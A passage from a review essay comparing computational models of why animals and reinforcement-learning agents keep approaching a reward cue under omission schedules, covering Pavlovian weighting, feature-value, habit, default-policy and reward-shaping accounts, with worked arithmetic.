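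ω may not be constant. Dayan and colleagues expected it to be fairly high by default, because the usefulness of approach has been tested over a long evolutionary history, but they also expected it to change with an animal's experience of how well its Pavlovian responses work. They thought these responses would interfere less with planning than with habit, because a planning animal can foresee the consequences of approaching. That would explain why some misbehavior emerges only after long training, as habit takes over from planning. For example, the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland described animals that learned to drop an object down a chute for food and later became unable to let go of it.

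Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, made the idea of a changing weight precise. They treat the two controllers as rival predictors of reward: a Pavlovian one that uses only the cue, and an instrumental one that uses both the cue and the action. The instrumental predictor is more flexible, but with little data it is more likely to fit noise. If actions don't affect the reward, that flexibility brings no benefit, and the simpler Pavlovian predictor should have more influence.

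The weight in this theory is the probability that rewards are uncontrollable, given everything the agent has seen. After each trial, the agent multiplies the odds in favor of the Pavlovian predictor by the probability that predictor assigned to the outcome, then divides by the probability the instrumental predictor assigned to it.

They tested the theory online with 314 people, after excluding others for poor accuracy. Participants learned whether to press the space bar when they saw each of several colored squares. One square gave a reward 75% of the time if they pressed, and another did so if they didn't press. A third square, the decoy, made rewards seem more or less controllable. People were more biased toward pressing when control was low, as the theory predicts, though the differences were small (0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations in the two experiments). A model with a changing weight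 also fitted the choices better than one with a fixed weight. However, pressing a space bar isn't a movement toward the square, so the task measures a bias toward acting rather than approach to a cue.

Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh (2021), in *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, reanalyzed two earlier experiments that also included punishments, and the model with a changing Pavlovian weight again fit best. Certain brain rhythms over the frontal cortex, which earlier work had linked to suppressing Pavlovian biases, were weaker when the estimated weight was higher. However, activity in one frontal region increased with the weight, the opposite of what most earlier studies would have suggested.

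Dorfman and Gershman left negative automaintenance as a problem for future work, and their update rule shows why it is difficult. If an agent refrains on 60% of omission trials and has learned the outcomes of both actions, its Pavlovian predictor gives reward a probability of 0.6 on every trial, while its instrumental predictor is always right. Each rewarded trial multiplies the odds in favor of the Pavlovian predictor by 0.6, and each unrewarded one multiplies them by 0.4. Ten trials, six of them rewarded, reduce the odds more than 800-fold. The Pavlovian predictor soon has almost no weight, so approach should disappear. Dorfman and Gershman did find that the bias toward pressing declined over trials, but the Williamses' pigeons kept pecking.

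Mahajan and colleagues set ω more simply, as a constant times a running average of the size of recent prediction errors, so the agent relies more on its fear responses when outcomes are more surprising. In a simulated maze with painful squares, this agent suffered almost as little pain as the safest fixed-ω agent and reached its goal much more efficiently than that agent did. In a virtual-reality task, 28 people touched or withdrew from jellyfish that could give them shocks. A changing ω fitted their choices better than a constant one, although direct measures of the bias showed no significant effect. The researchers don't claim that a separate fear system is necessary, since an instrumental learner with a stronger aversion to punishment might behave similarly.

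If the same rule governed approach to reward, ω under omission would depend on which errors the agent averaged. If it averaged the errors in its action values, ω would fall to zero once it had learned that refraining is always rewarded and approaching never is. Averaging the errors in the value of the cue could keep ω above zero, because those errors persist for as long as the agent sometimes approaches and sometimes refrains.

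*Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) reviews a related proposal in which an agent compares the errors of a stimulus-based system and an action-based system, then relies on whichever has been more accurate. Under an omission rule, the action-based system makes fewer errors, so this scheme should also shift control away from the cue.

If ω is a free parameter, the equation can accommodate persistent pecking but doesn't explain its strength. Making ω depend on controllability or accuracy explains that strength but implies that approach should fade under omission, where actions completely determine the reward. Approach could still persist if evolution set a minimum below which experience can't push ω, or if pigeons adjust ω very slowly, but neither explanation follows from the theories of arbitration. Those theories would fit better with Sanabria and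 colleagues' finding that the omission rule nearly eliminated pecking.

Algermissen and den Ouden, in *Goal-directed recruitment of Pavlovian biases through selective visual attention*, raise a similar objection from human behavior. Pavlovian biases often cause slips in situations that people know well, which they shouldn't do if they are defaults for unfamiliar or uncontrollable situations. They propose instead that a person's plan of action directs attention toward information about reward or punishment, which then influences the Pavlovian response. The pull of a cue would then depend partly on where the agent looks, which might explain why Hershberger's most successful chick did so well as long as it didn't look at the cup.

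## The case for values attached to objects rather than actions

If a cue's pull depends on where an animal looks, its value has to belong to a particular object. The equation of Dayan and colleagues has a single value, v, for the whole situation. That is enough for one key, but the Williamses' pigeons moved their pecks to a harmless second key, and the equation has no rule for dividing v between approaching one key and approaching the other. Lesaint and colleagues raise this objection and instead give each object its own feature value, which acts as a bonus for actions directed at that object.

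Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014) first developed the model for rats in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, to explain an autoshaping experiment by Shelly Flagel's group. A lever slid into the chamber for eight seconds, and then a food pellet dropped into a nearby feeder, whatever the rat did. Some rats, called sign-trackers, came to approach the lever and bite it, while others, called goal-trackers, went to the feeder and put their heads in. The pigeon version keeps the model's two learning systems and adds an assumption about refraining from pecking.

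### A planner and a feature learner

One of the two learners is a planner. It learns which state follows each action, T, and which actions bring reward, R, and uses this knowledge to work out the value of each action:

q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max q(s′, b)

The advantage of an action, A(s, a), is its value minus the value of the best action available in state s, so the best action has an advantage of zero and any other action has a negative one.

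The other learner stores one number, V(f), for each object f, such as the key, the feeder or the food. Whenever the agent acts, the learner updates the value of the object at which the action was directed:

V(f) ← V(f) + ηδ, where δ = r + γ max V(f′) − V(f)

This is almost the Q-learning rule, but with objects in place of actions, so the "max" term refers to the most valuable object in the next state. The modelers specify which object each action is directed at.

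The agent adds up the two learners' outputs and chooses by softmax:

strength of action a = (1 − ω) A(s, a) + ω V(f)

Refraining from a peck is an exception and gets no bonus from V(f).

*Modelling animal conditioning with factored representations in dual-learning systems* (Lesaint, 2014) lists the settings for the pigeon simulations. The simulated sign-trackers have ω = 0.9 and the goal-trackers ω = 0.2. Both have a learning rate of 0.2, a discount factor of 0.9 and a softmax temperature of 0.15 (a choice steepness µ of about 6.7). The two groups start with different values for going to the key, to reflect different prior training, but this difference has no lasting effect.

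### One rewarded trial and one cancelled trial

Suppose V(key) is 0.5, food is worth 1 and the feeder is worth less than the key. The light comes on and the simulated pigeon goes to the key. No food has appeared yet, and the key is still the most valuable object, so δ = 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05, and V(key) falls to 0.49. The pigeon then does not peck, and food appears. Now δ = 0.9 × 1 − 0.49 = 0.41, and V(key) rises to 0.57. The pigeon walks to the feeder and eats.

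On the next trial it goes to the key again, which lowers V(key) slightly to 0.56. This time it pecks, the light goes out, and no food comes. δ is −0.56, so V(key) drops to 0.45.

After learning the task, the planner assigns a value of 0.81 to refraining from pecking the key, because the reward comes two steps later, and 0 to pecking. The feature learner has only one value, V(key), which both actions change. V(key) rises when the pigeon refrains and gets food, which makes a peck more likely next time. It falls when the pigeon pecks and loses the food, but it contains no information about whether the peck was responsible. V(key) would settle at the same average if an experimenter withheld food at random on the same proportion of visits.

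For a pigeon at the key, the difference between the strengths of refraining and pecking is

(1 − ω) × 0.81 − ω V(key)

This is the equation of Dayan and colleagues with V(key) in place of v and a slightly smaller reward for refraining, and it has the same kind of equilibrium. Ignoring trial-to-trial fluctuations, the published settings imply that a sign-tracker pecks on about 70% of its visits to the key, with V(key) near 0.24, and a goal-tracker pecks on about 4%, with V(key) near 0.8. So for a single key, feature values add little to the older account of why an agent fails to refrain from pecking, but they matter more for explaining which object it approaches.

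### Why having two learners is not enough

Lesaint and colleagues argue that combining two standard learners wouldn't produce persistent pecking. Both would eventually reach the same optimal policy, so their relative weights wouldn't matter unless their parameters were very different and possibly unusual. They had tested a similar combination on the rat task, pairing the planner with an ordinary learner that had no feature values. Both learners favored going straight to the feeder, and no value of the weighting parameter ω produced sign-trackers.

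The argument is sound if both learners meet the conditions for convergence. Conflict between planning and habit is then not enough to explain the pecking, because a habit learned under the omission rule would be a habit of not pecking.

The planner isn't essential either. Lesaint and colleagues acknowledge that no data on negative automaintenance require a planner, and that an ordinary learner without a model of the task would have given similar results. But the simulated pigeons do need a learner that can't distinguish pecking the key from leaving it alone.

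The rats' behavior alone doesn't show that such a learner uses feature values. Lesaint and colleagues also tried giving a bonus like Dayan and colleagues' to the lever alone, and to both the lever and the feeder, and both versions produced sign-trackers and goal-trackers. The evidence for the full model came from recordings of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and from a drug experiment. Before each of seven sessions, Flagel's group gave rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, then tested them without it in an eighth. The goal-trackers went to the feeder about as often as undrugged rats did, so they had learned despite the drug. The sign-trackers behaved as if they were new to the task. According to a common theory, bursts of dopamine carry the prediction error δ. The feature learner needs δ and the planner doesn't, so the model reproduces this difference. The versions without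 a planner did not.

In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015) also found that after the sugar reward was made less desirable, rats visited the feeder less but approached the lever as much as before. A stored value for the lever could explain this, since it wouldn't change until the rat had new experience with the lever. But a 2018 study by Derman and colleagues found that sign-tracking declined when the reward lost its value. In *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model*, Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019) reply that this study had no goal-trackers for comparison, and that a feature learner can also adjust in a simple task once it has experienced the new outcome. That reply makes the model harder to refute, because the model can then fit either result.

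### What the simulated pigeons did

Lesaint and colleagues simulated eight sign-trackers and eight goal-trackers in sessions of 50 trials. The sign-trackers lost almost half of the 50 rewards per session and didn't improve. Their pecking started and stopped as the value of the key rose and fell. The goal-trackers soon stopped pecking.

The simulation with two keys used the same settings as the one for sign-trackers. The path to food is equally short from either key, so the planner assigns both approaches the same value, and the feature learner's values determine the choice. Food always follows the harmless key, but it follows the other key only when the pigeon does not peck it, so the harmless key acquires the higher value and attracts the pecks. When the keys swap roles, each peck at the previously preferred key cancels a meal. With the published settings, five such losses in a row would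 reduce that key's value from 0.83 to 0.25. The simulated pigeons switched keys soon after each reversal, as the real pigeons had.

The model's best result is that a learner that can't represent the effects of its pecks still reproduces the birds' switching, which had looked like evidence that the birds understood those effects. The learner only has to learn which key more often precedes food, and the model needed no new parameter.

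The evidence from the original task is weaker. Lesaint and colleagues tuned the parameters by hand and aimed only to match the general pattern of the data, because they lacked records detailed enough for a proper statistical fit. They gave ω = 0.9 to most of the Williamses' pigeons and ω = 0.2 to those of Sanabria and colleagues, who had found little persistent pecking. On this view, the two laboratories happened to have different kinds of birds. That is possible, since the proportion of sign-trackers among rats varies between suppliers. But the laboratories' procedures also differed, and the simulation used the same task for both, so ω has to account for nearly all of the disagreement. Lesaint and colleagues accept that procedure may have played a part and suggest that a larger group of pigeons might contain both kinds.

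### The bonus that refraining does not get

Lesaint and colleagues assume that refraining gets no bonus. They justify this with studies in which people learned to act for a reward more easily than they learned to hold back for one. But their update rule treats refraining as directed at the key, so food that follows refraining raises V(key), even though refraining gets no bonus from that value.

If refraining did get the bonus, ωV(key) would appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. The key's value would still attract the agent from elsewhere in the chamber, but would no longer affect whether it pecked on arrival. Only the planner's contribution would remain, which for a sign-tracker with ω = 0.9 would favor refraining by 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081. This is small compared with the softmax temperature of 0.15, so the agent would still peck on about 37% of its visits, compared with about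 70% under the published rule.

A high ω increases the influence of the key's value, but it also weakens the planner so much that the agent chooses partly at random. Roughly half of the sign-tracker's pecks at the key could therefore occur without any attraction to it at the moment of choice. An agent that used the planner alone at the same temperature would peck on fewer than 1% of visits. If a high-ω agent keeps pecking, researchers should check how much of the pecking comes from attraction and how much from the added randomness.

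The assumption also brings back a problem that feature values were supposed to solve. Dayan and colleagues had to assume that the built-in response was to approach. Lesaint and colleagues no longer have to specify which key attracts the agent, but they still have to specify that the attraction favors pecking the key over standing next to it.

### The values that fall between trials

The model needs another rule to explain why the agent goes to the key in the first place. Food always comes from the feeder, so the feeder might otherwise acquire the highest value. Lesaint and colleagues therefore reduce V(feeder) by 30% after every trial. They reason that between trials the key is dark, while the feeder is still there but brings no food. They don't simulate the time between trials, so the agent never learns this reduction from experience.

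With the published settings, an agent that goes to the feeder on every trial would have a V(feeder) at the start of a trial of about 0.83 without the reduction and about 0.28 with it. The key is worth only about 0.24 to an agent that keeps pecking, because its own pecks keep lowering the value. Without the reduction, even an agent with ω = 0.9 would therefore end up going straight to the feeder on more than 90% of trials and would lose very little food. Its feature learner still could not tell pecking from refraining, but the agent would seldom be near the key.

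The simulation of the constantly lit key depends on a similar adjustment, so here too the model describes the data more than it predicts them. The key loses 20% of its value between trials, which makes it less attractive than a key that lights up just before food, but not less attractive than the feeder. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that differences in this percentage between birds could explain why some ignored the constant key even when it was the only key.

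On average, guinea pigs approached the cue during autoshaping and switched to the feeder under the omission rule. Lesaint and colleagues say the model can easily explain this switch with a fairly high ω and a small reduction between trials. An agent that stops approaching the cue may therefore still have a strong feature learner, which now assigns a higher value to another object.

### Changing the interval between trials

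The between-trial rule leads to a testable prediction. If the feeder loses value because rats visit it between trials and find it empty, longer intervals should produce more sign-tracking. In *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval*, Lee, Gentry and colleagues (2018) used autoshaping, with no omission rule, to train 12 rats with an average of 120 seconds between trials and 7 with 60 seconds.

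During the interval, the long-interval rats spent an average of 15.1 seconds at the feeder, compared with 6.8 seconds for the short-interval rats. They also favored the lever more on all four measures of behavior. This difference in preference came mostly from the long-interval rats, who clearly preferred the lever by the second half of training. Over all ten sessions, the short-interval rats leaned slightly toward the feeder, but this was reliable on only one of the four measures.

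The result supports the prediction, but other explanations are possible. Animals generally learn about a cue faster when the wait between trials is long compared with how long the cue lasts. Lee and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because both groups seemed to learn at a similar speed. They note that a better test would change how often rats visit the feeder without changing the wait between trials.

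Cinotti and colleagues then simulated the experiment, with a reduction of 1% between trials for the short interval and 10% for the long one. Agents that used only the feature learner went to the feeder much more often when the interval was short, while agents that used only the planner hardly changed. Cinotti and colleagues therefore point out that the rats' response to the interval isn't strong evidence for a combination of two learners, since the feature learner can produce it alone. The model does predict that in a mixed population, a short enough interval could turn every animal into a goal-tracker, but no interval would be long enough to turn them all into sign-trackers, because those that rely on the planner would keep going to the feeder.

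The long-interval rats released more dopamine when the food arrived, which the original model didn't reproduce. Cinotti and colleagues matched this result only after changing the model's list of objects so that eating counted as an action directed at the feeder instead of at the food. They acknowledged that this made the list less realistic. The change also made goal-tracking slightly more common, because the feeder now gained value even on trials when the rat had gone to the lever first. Which objects get credit is therefore partly the modeler's choice, and that choice affects what the agent approaches.

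The other result was that, in later sessions, the short-interval rats went to the feeder for about two seconds when the lever appeared and then moved to the lever. The original model allows only one choice per trial. When Cinotti and colleagues allowed a second, the simulated animals did the reverse, going to the feeder more in the second half of the cue. They suggest that the rats returned to the lever because they were uncertain about its value, which was still changing, but the model has no term for uncertainty.

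Lesaint and colleagues predict that pigeons under the omission rule would peck less at the key that cancels food if a door closed off the feeder between trials. The door would not change the omission rule or the bird's ω, but the feeder would keep more of its value and compete better with the key.

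## The case that no separate Pavlovian channel is needed

Dayan et al. and Lesaint et al. both added a term to the choice rule that draws the agent toward a valued cue. If a learner without such a term also kept approaching the cue, persistent approach would be much weaker evidence for a separate Pavlovian channel.

However, the pigeons' behavior is hard to reproduce. Birds that had never earned food by pecking the key began to peck it and kept pecking while they were still learning. They pecked mainly at lights that signalled when food was coming.

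### One learning rule for every connection

José Burgos's *Autoshaping and Automaintenance* (2007) comes closest to reproducing all of this. It uses a neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. A single learning rule changes every adjustable connection, whether or not the food depends on a response. Burgos's *Misbehavior in a Neural Network Model* (2015) describes the same model in more detail.

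The network has four layers, loosely based on the path from the senses to the muscles in vertebrate brains. Units in the input layer stand for cues and for food. The cue units feed two intermediate layers, one sensory and one motor, and these feed the output units, which stand for movements. Food has a fixed, strong connection to the output for a reflex such as chewing. It has no such connection to the output for the response of interest, here pecking a key, so only cues can produce that response. The cues' connections start out weak.

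The learning signal comes from a unit that represents the brain's dopamine cells. Food fully activates this unit. Connections grow stronger whenever the unit's activity rises by more than 0.05 from one time step to the next, and larger rises strengthen them more. After enough pairings with food, the cue can activate the dopamine unit by itself, so learning can continue for a while without food. A similar signal, from units that represent the hippocampus, adjusts the connections on the sensory side.

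The dopamine signal spreads widely, whether or not the response contributed to the arrival of food. The model follows a principle that John Donahoe and colleagues proposed in 1982, that cues present when a reward arrives come to control every response occurring at that moment.

Under the omission rule, though, food never follows a response. It may still strengthen the connections that produce responses, because the network's outputs are graded. In his 2015 simulations, Burgos counted an output as a response only if its activation reached 0.5. An activation of 0.3 would not cancel the food, and the food would strengthen the connections that had produced that activation. The activation would grow until it reached the threshold and cancelled the food, then shrink for lack of food. Pigeons may go through something similar, since grain can reward their movements toward the key before they ever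 peck it.

Burgos also modelled the close view of the key that a bird gets when it pecks, by making some input units active only when the network responded. He ran four simulations, each with four networks and an A-B-A design. In phase A, food followed the cue whatever the network did, while in phase B a response cancelled the food.

The first simulation used fully connected networks with the strongest feedback from responding, and it reproduced autoshaping and negative automaintenance. The other three used networks with fewer connections, so that the cue and the feedback did not compete. Responding was substantial with the strongest feedback, intermediate with moderate feedback, and much weaker with none. The model therefore implies that an animal or agent would persist less if responding didn't change what it sensed.

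This network can learn to approach without first being rewarded for it, and its response depends on the pairing of cue and food. The learning rule also suggests that responding could continue indefinitely, because each time the response fades, the food returns and strengthens it. Dayan and colleagues' equation contains the same kind of balance.

The model does less well on how cues compete. In a standard demonstration called blocking, an animal first learns that a tone predicts food. The experimenter then adds a light to the tone, and the animal learns little about the light because the tone already predicts the food. Donahoe, Burgos and colleagues reported in 1993 that their networks showed blocking. *Unified-theory-of-reinforcement neural networks do not simulate the blocking effect* (2015) replicated the networks and traced the result to an artifact, the networks' inability to produce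 the same learned response to more than one stimulus. So it is doubtful that these networks favor a cue for the information it carries, as the Williamses' pigeons seemed to.

### A default that is costly to override

Habit might also explain why an agent keeps approaching. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, built an agent from two neural networks with the same size and the same inputs. The control network chooses the actions. The other network produces a default policy, a simple, slowly changing habit of action, and the control network pays a cost for departing from it. The control network maximizes

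expected reward − α · KL(π‖π₀)

Here π is the control policy and π₀ is the default policy. The KL divergence measures how much π's action probabilities differ from π₀'s, and α is the penalty per unit of divergence, set to 0.1 in most of the simulations. The default network learns to copy the control network's action probabilities, but noise in its connections keeps it simple.

Agents with such a default learned new tasks faster than agents without one, provided that the new tasks resembled the old ones. But the default also makes agents slower to give up a well-practiced action. Moskovitz and colleagues tested this with a choice between pressing a lever and "leisure". For the first 100 to 2,000 trials, depending on the agent, pressing gave a reward of 1 half the time and leisure always gave a reward of 0.1. For the next 750 trials, pressing gave no reward.

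In the omission condition, leisure now gave a reward of 0.1 half the time and 1.1 the other half, so each press gave up a 50% chance of the full reward. In the other condition, leisure still gave 0.1, and pressing was no longer rewarded. Moskovitz and colleagues call this contingency degradation, but psychologists normally call it extinction. Contingency degradation usually refers to a procedure in which rewards continue whether or not the animal presses.

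The longer an agent had trained in the first phase, the more it still pressed at the end of the 750 trials. Removing the default policy weakened this effect. Moskovitz and colleagues plot and discuss the result for the degradation condition only, and for omission they give just the set-up. Their objective nevertheless implies how the two conditions should differ. Once the control network has adapted to a given default,

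odds of leisure = odds of leisure under the default × e^(difference in average pay / α)

Leisure yields 0.6 more than pressing under omission, but only 0.1 more under degradation. With α = 0.1, these differences multiply the default's odds of leisure by 403 under omission and by 2.7 under degradation. The table gives the resulting rates of pressing for defaults of different strengths, calculated from the equation rather than simulated.

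| Pressing under the default policy | Pressing under omission | Pressing under degradation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 27% |
| 90% | 2% | 77% |
| 99% | 20% | 97% |
| 99.9% | 71% | 99.7% |

An agent with a strong default could therefore press on most omission trials, but it should still press less than under degradation, because it loses more by pressing. The same arithmetic explains why the length of training matters. During the first phase, pressing yielded 0.4 more than leisure on average, so the control policy's odds of pressing were 55 times those of the default. Each time the default came to match the control policy, the control policy's odds grew by another factor of 55.

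The same process can also reduce pressing. Suppose the default presses on 99.9% of trials when the omission rule begins, so that the agent presses on 71%. Once the default has also fallen to 71%, the agent will press on only 0.6%, and with enough learning pressing should disappear.

It might not disappear if the default is too simple to distinguish omission trials from others. In another of Moskovitz and colleagues' simulations, a signal indicated which of two places in a grid an agent had to reach. One place was the goal 90% of the time. The default network learned to ignore the signal, and when the researchers removed the control network, the agent always went to the more common goal.

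Suppose, similarly, that approaching a cue yields a reward of 1 on 95% of trials and refraining yields nothing, while the omission rule applies on the other 5%. A signal shows which rule is in force, but the default does not depend on it. An agent that always approaches earns 0.95 per trial and incurs no penalty, because its default also comes to approach every time. An agent that follows the signal perfectly earns 1, but its average departure from the default is 0.199. At α = 0.1 the penalty for this departure is 0.02, so following the signal is worthwhile. At α = 0.5 the penalty is 0.10, which leaves a net reward of 0.90. The agent then does better by approaching on every trial, and it would keep losing the reward on omission trials however long it trained.

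So the default policy can produce lasting approach without any attraction to the cue, but only if approach was rewarded earlier or is still rewarded on other trials. Under the omission rule alone, an agent starting with no preference would learn to refrain by default, so this account can't explain why the Williamses' ten untrained birds began to peck. The default also doesn't favor cues. If turning away from the light had been rewarded in the first phase, the agent would keep turning away.

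### Habits that ignore reward

Moskovitz and colleagues took the lever task from *Habits without Values* (2019), in which Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed a still simpler kind of habit. In their model, an action becomes more habitual each time the agent takes it, whatever follows. If h is the strength of a habit and η its learning rate, the updates after each choice are:

- for the action taken: h ← h + η(1 − h)
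- for every other action: h ← h + η(0 − h)

Reward matters only indirectly, because a separate goal-directed system makes rewarded actions more frequent. The default policy of Moskovitz and colleagues is similar, but it copies action probabilities instead of the actions themselves, and its complexity is limited.

A habit of this kind can sustain itself. Suppose the habit has a share w of control, the action values have the rest, and the agent chooses by softmax with µ = 5. At w = 0.9, the equations have two stable outcomes under the omission rule. An agent that begins with a strong habit of approaching will settle at approaching on about 98% of trials, while one that begins without the habit will normally settle at 0.7%. If habits change slowly, either state can last very long, even though the agent has learned that refraining earns a reward of 1 and approaching earns nothing.

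With ω = 0.9 and the same µ, the Pavlovian equation instead predicts approach on 70% of trials, whatever the agent did before. If earlier training determines whether agents of the same design persist, habit is the better explanation. The Williamses' pigeons don't fit the habit model well, at least with these settings, because they pecked at intermediate rates that rose and fell, whether or not pecking had ever earned them grain.

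Experiments on people give some support to the idea of habits without values. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) separately varied how often participants made a response and how much it was worth. The more often participants had chosen a response in training, the stronger the habit was in the test. This kind of habit was largely unrelated to the usual measures of habit, which are based on value.

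Bernard Balleine and Amir Dezfouli argue in *Hierarchical Action Control* that some apparent habits are parts of longer, goal-directed sequences. They cite an experiment in which rats learned two sequences of actions, each leading to its own outcome. When one outcome lost its value, or no longer depended on its sequence, the rats' individual responses seemed unaffected, but the rats performed the sequence for that outcome less. An agent's approach to a cue could likewise look insensitive to reward if the experimenter measured only one step of a longer plan.

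It is also unclear how much long practice makes people insensitive to a change of rule. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three preregistered experiments in which some participants spent three days pressing a key that made a reward more likely. Pressing then began to make the reward less likely, which resembles an omission rule. The heavily trained participants reduced their pressing just as much as those with less training. This weakens the case that overtraining by itself causes persistence. Habit could still explain persistence in an artificial agent, because its designer can make its habits as strong as they like.

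The recent paper *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* tries to derive both habits and Pavlovian influences from a single learner. Its habit simulations trained agents for between 1 and 40 sessions and then changed the value of the outcome from 1 to −1, to test whether responding depends on that value. An omission rule instead changes how responding affects the outcome, while the outcome keeps its full value.

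### Confused situations and missing experience

An agent that can't tell omission trials from trials on which only approach is rewarded may approach on both, however long it learns. The way it stores values can make this worse. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (2016) considers an action that gives a reward of +5 for a long run of trials and then −10 for an equally long run, with nothing to show which run is in progress. An ordinary learner's estimate of the action's value moves toward +5 during one run and toward −10 during the next. If the agent's value estimates can only rise, the estimate stays at +5 and the agent keeps returning to the action indefinitely, even during the runs of −10.

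In both examples, the action has to be rewarded at some point. Pecking the key never earned food for the Williamses' ten birds, but pecking at grain had done so all their lives, and a network that responded to a lit key as if it were grain might assign the same value to pecking it. However, in the Williamses' second experiment, a light that had no connection with food did not produce this pecking, and Woodruff and Starr's force-fed chicks had never pecked at food.

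A greedy learner that explores too little can also keep approaching forever, because it doesn't get enough experience of being rewarded for holding back. But most of the Williamses' birds held back often enough to be fed many times. Lack of such experience also can't explain why an artificial agent keeps approaching if it still collects a good share of the rewards.

It may still have failed to learn from that experience. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that neural networks can fit their earliest data so closely that later data no longer improves their behavior. In an extreme demonstration, they let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those points alone. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps of experience.

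In another experiment on the same task, they made an agent perform badly by updating it nine times per step. They then gave all the data it had collected to a fresh copy of the agent, which learned quickly. The data was good enough to learn from, but the first agent couldn't use it. Periodically resetting the last layers of the network, or in some cases the whole network, while keeping the stored data improved the results of all three learning algorithms they tried.

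A similar check would work for an agent that keeps approaching the cue under an omission rule. If a fresh copy trained on the same record of trials stops approaching, the original agent's training history is the likely cause, since both would have any built-in attraction to the cue. This kind of overfitting isn't specific to cues, and it could preserve whatever the agent happened to do early on, including staying away from the cue.

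### Goals left over from earlier training

An agent may also approach a cue because it once had the goal of reaching something similar. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how such goals carry over. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and color in small mazes. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one goal for three million steps. Others trained on one goal for three million steps and then on a different goal for another three million.

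Brown and Young tested each agent in mazes that contained two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 attempts for each pair. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects, but they mostly did. When the researchers gave each object a single score, the scores correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

The agents' preferences reflected their whole training history. Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage of training, even if the second goal didn't share them. Agents generally followed shape more than color, and a cross attracted them more than any other shape. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the feature that was new in the second stage gained much less than it otherwise would have. This resembles blocking, although the mazes contained no cue that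 merely predicted a reward.

Brown and Young used these regularities to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the large network with a few numbers that determine how likely the agent is to reach each object. It then simulates training by adjusting these numbers, stage by stage, in the direction that increases reward. The predictions were accurate even for types of training history they hadn't used to fit the method.

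The same reasoning indicates when an old goal should survive an omission rule. Suppose a single number, w, represents the pull of the cue, and the agent approaches with the logistic probability σ(w). Its expected reward under the omission rule is 1 − σ(w), and the slope of this reward with respect to w is

−σ(w)(1 − σ(w))

The slope is always negative, so learning keeps reducing w, though slowly if the agent starts out nearly certain to approach. If the cue doesn't appear during the new training, the slope is zero and w doesn't change. Brown and Young's agents were in roughly this situation. The second-stage mazes in this part of the study contained only the new goal, so the agents had no chance to learn that pursuing the old one reduced their reward.

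Leftover goals therefore explain approach well in a frozen agent, but poorly in one that has lost many rewards while learning under the omission rule. They also require that the agent was once rewarded for reaching the object or something that resembles it. A cue with an especially noticeable shape could attract such an agent more than a better predictor of reward would.

### Whether the influence is still separate

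Supporters of a Pavlovian channel can reply that a network may contain a Pavlovian influence without having a part labelled "Pavlovian". In Burgos's network, food strengthens the connections from the cue to the response whether or not the response produced the food. The response therefore depends on what the cue predicts, even when responding cancels the reward. By the usual definition that is a Pavlovian influence, even though the network has only one learning rule.

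Burgos's 2015 simulations show how such an influence can compete with instrumental behavior. They model misbehavior like that of the Brelands' animals, which couldn't let go of a token they had to give up for food. Each network had separate outputs for the reflex-like response and the response that earned the reward. The reflex-like output inhibited the other output in the food network, excited it in the water network, and had no connection to it in the network for a sexual partner. Misbehavior interfered most with the rewarded response in the food network and least in the partner network. All the networks used the same learning rule, so the difference came from the wiring between the two outputs.

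The two networks in Moskovitz and colleagues' agent also developed separate functions without separate instructions. Both received the same inputs, but one came to represent the current goal and the other did not. The division wasn't wholly spontaneous, because the designers provided two networks and penalized only one for complexity. Still, the result makes it plausible that a single large network could develop partly separate pathways for what a cue predicts and for what an action achieves.

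One weakness of this reply is that almost any behavior can be written as the sum of two influences if their weights are free. A Pavlovian influence should count as separate only if a researcher can change it on its own. Weakening it should reduce approach to the cue without making the agent worse at learning which actions lead to reward. It should also grow and shrink with the reward that the cue predicts, even when the consequences of approaching stay the same. The default policy fails this last condition because it depends on what the agent has done in the past. Burgos's network may well meet it, in which case his model removes the need for a second learning rule but not for a Pavlovian influence.

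## Agents whose training reward includes the cue

The explanations so far assume that the agent learns from the same reward that the experimenter counts. But an agent rewarded only for finishing a long task learns slowly, so designers often add other rewards, such as one for reaching landmarks along the way. If the cue is one of these landmarks, the agent can lose the task reward by approaching it and still maximize its return.

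Suppose touching the cue earns an agent a bonus b immediately but cancels a reward of 1 that was due ten steps later. With a discount of γ = 0.9 per step, the cancelled reward is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 when the agent makes its choice. Touching the cue is therefore optimal when b exceeds 0.35, although an experimenter who counts only the task reward will see the agent lose it on every trial.

The threshold depends heavily on the discount factor, and on whether the agent can collect the bonus again by staying at the cue.

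| γ | Bonus needed if the cue pays once | Bonus needed if it pays on each of the ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.095 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models, draws the same distinction. A one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change which course of action the agent prefers. Bonuses that recur at every step are a bigger problem because they can reward the agent for dragging out the task.

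Unlike the Pavlovian term ωv, a cue bonus doesn't shrink as the agent loses rewards. Unless the agent chooses partly at random, it will therefore approach on every trial or on none, instead of settling at an intermediate rate.

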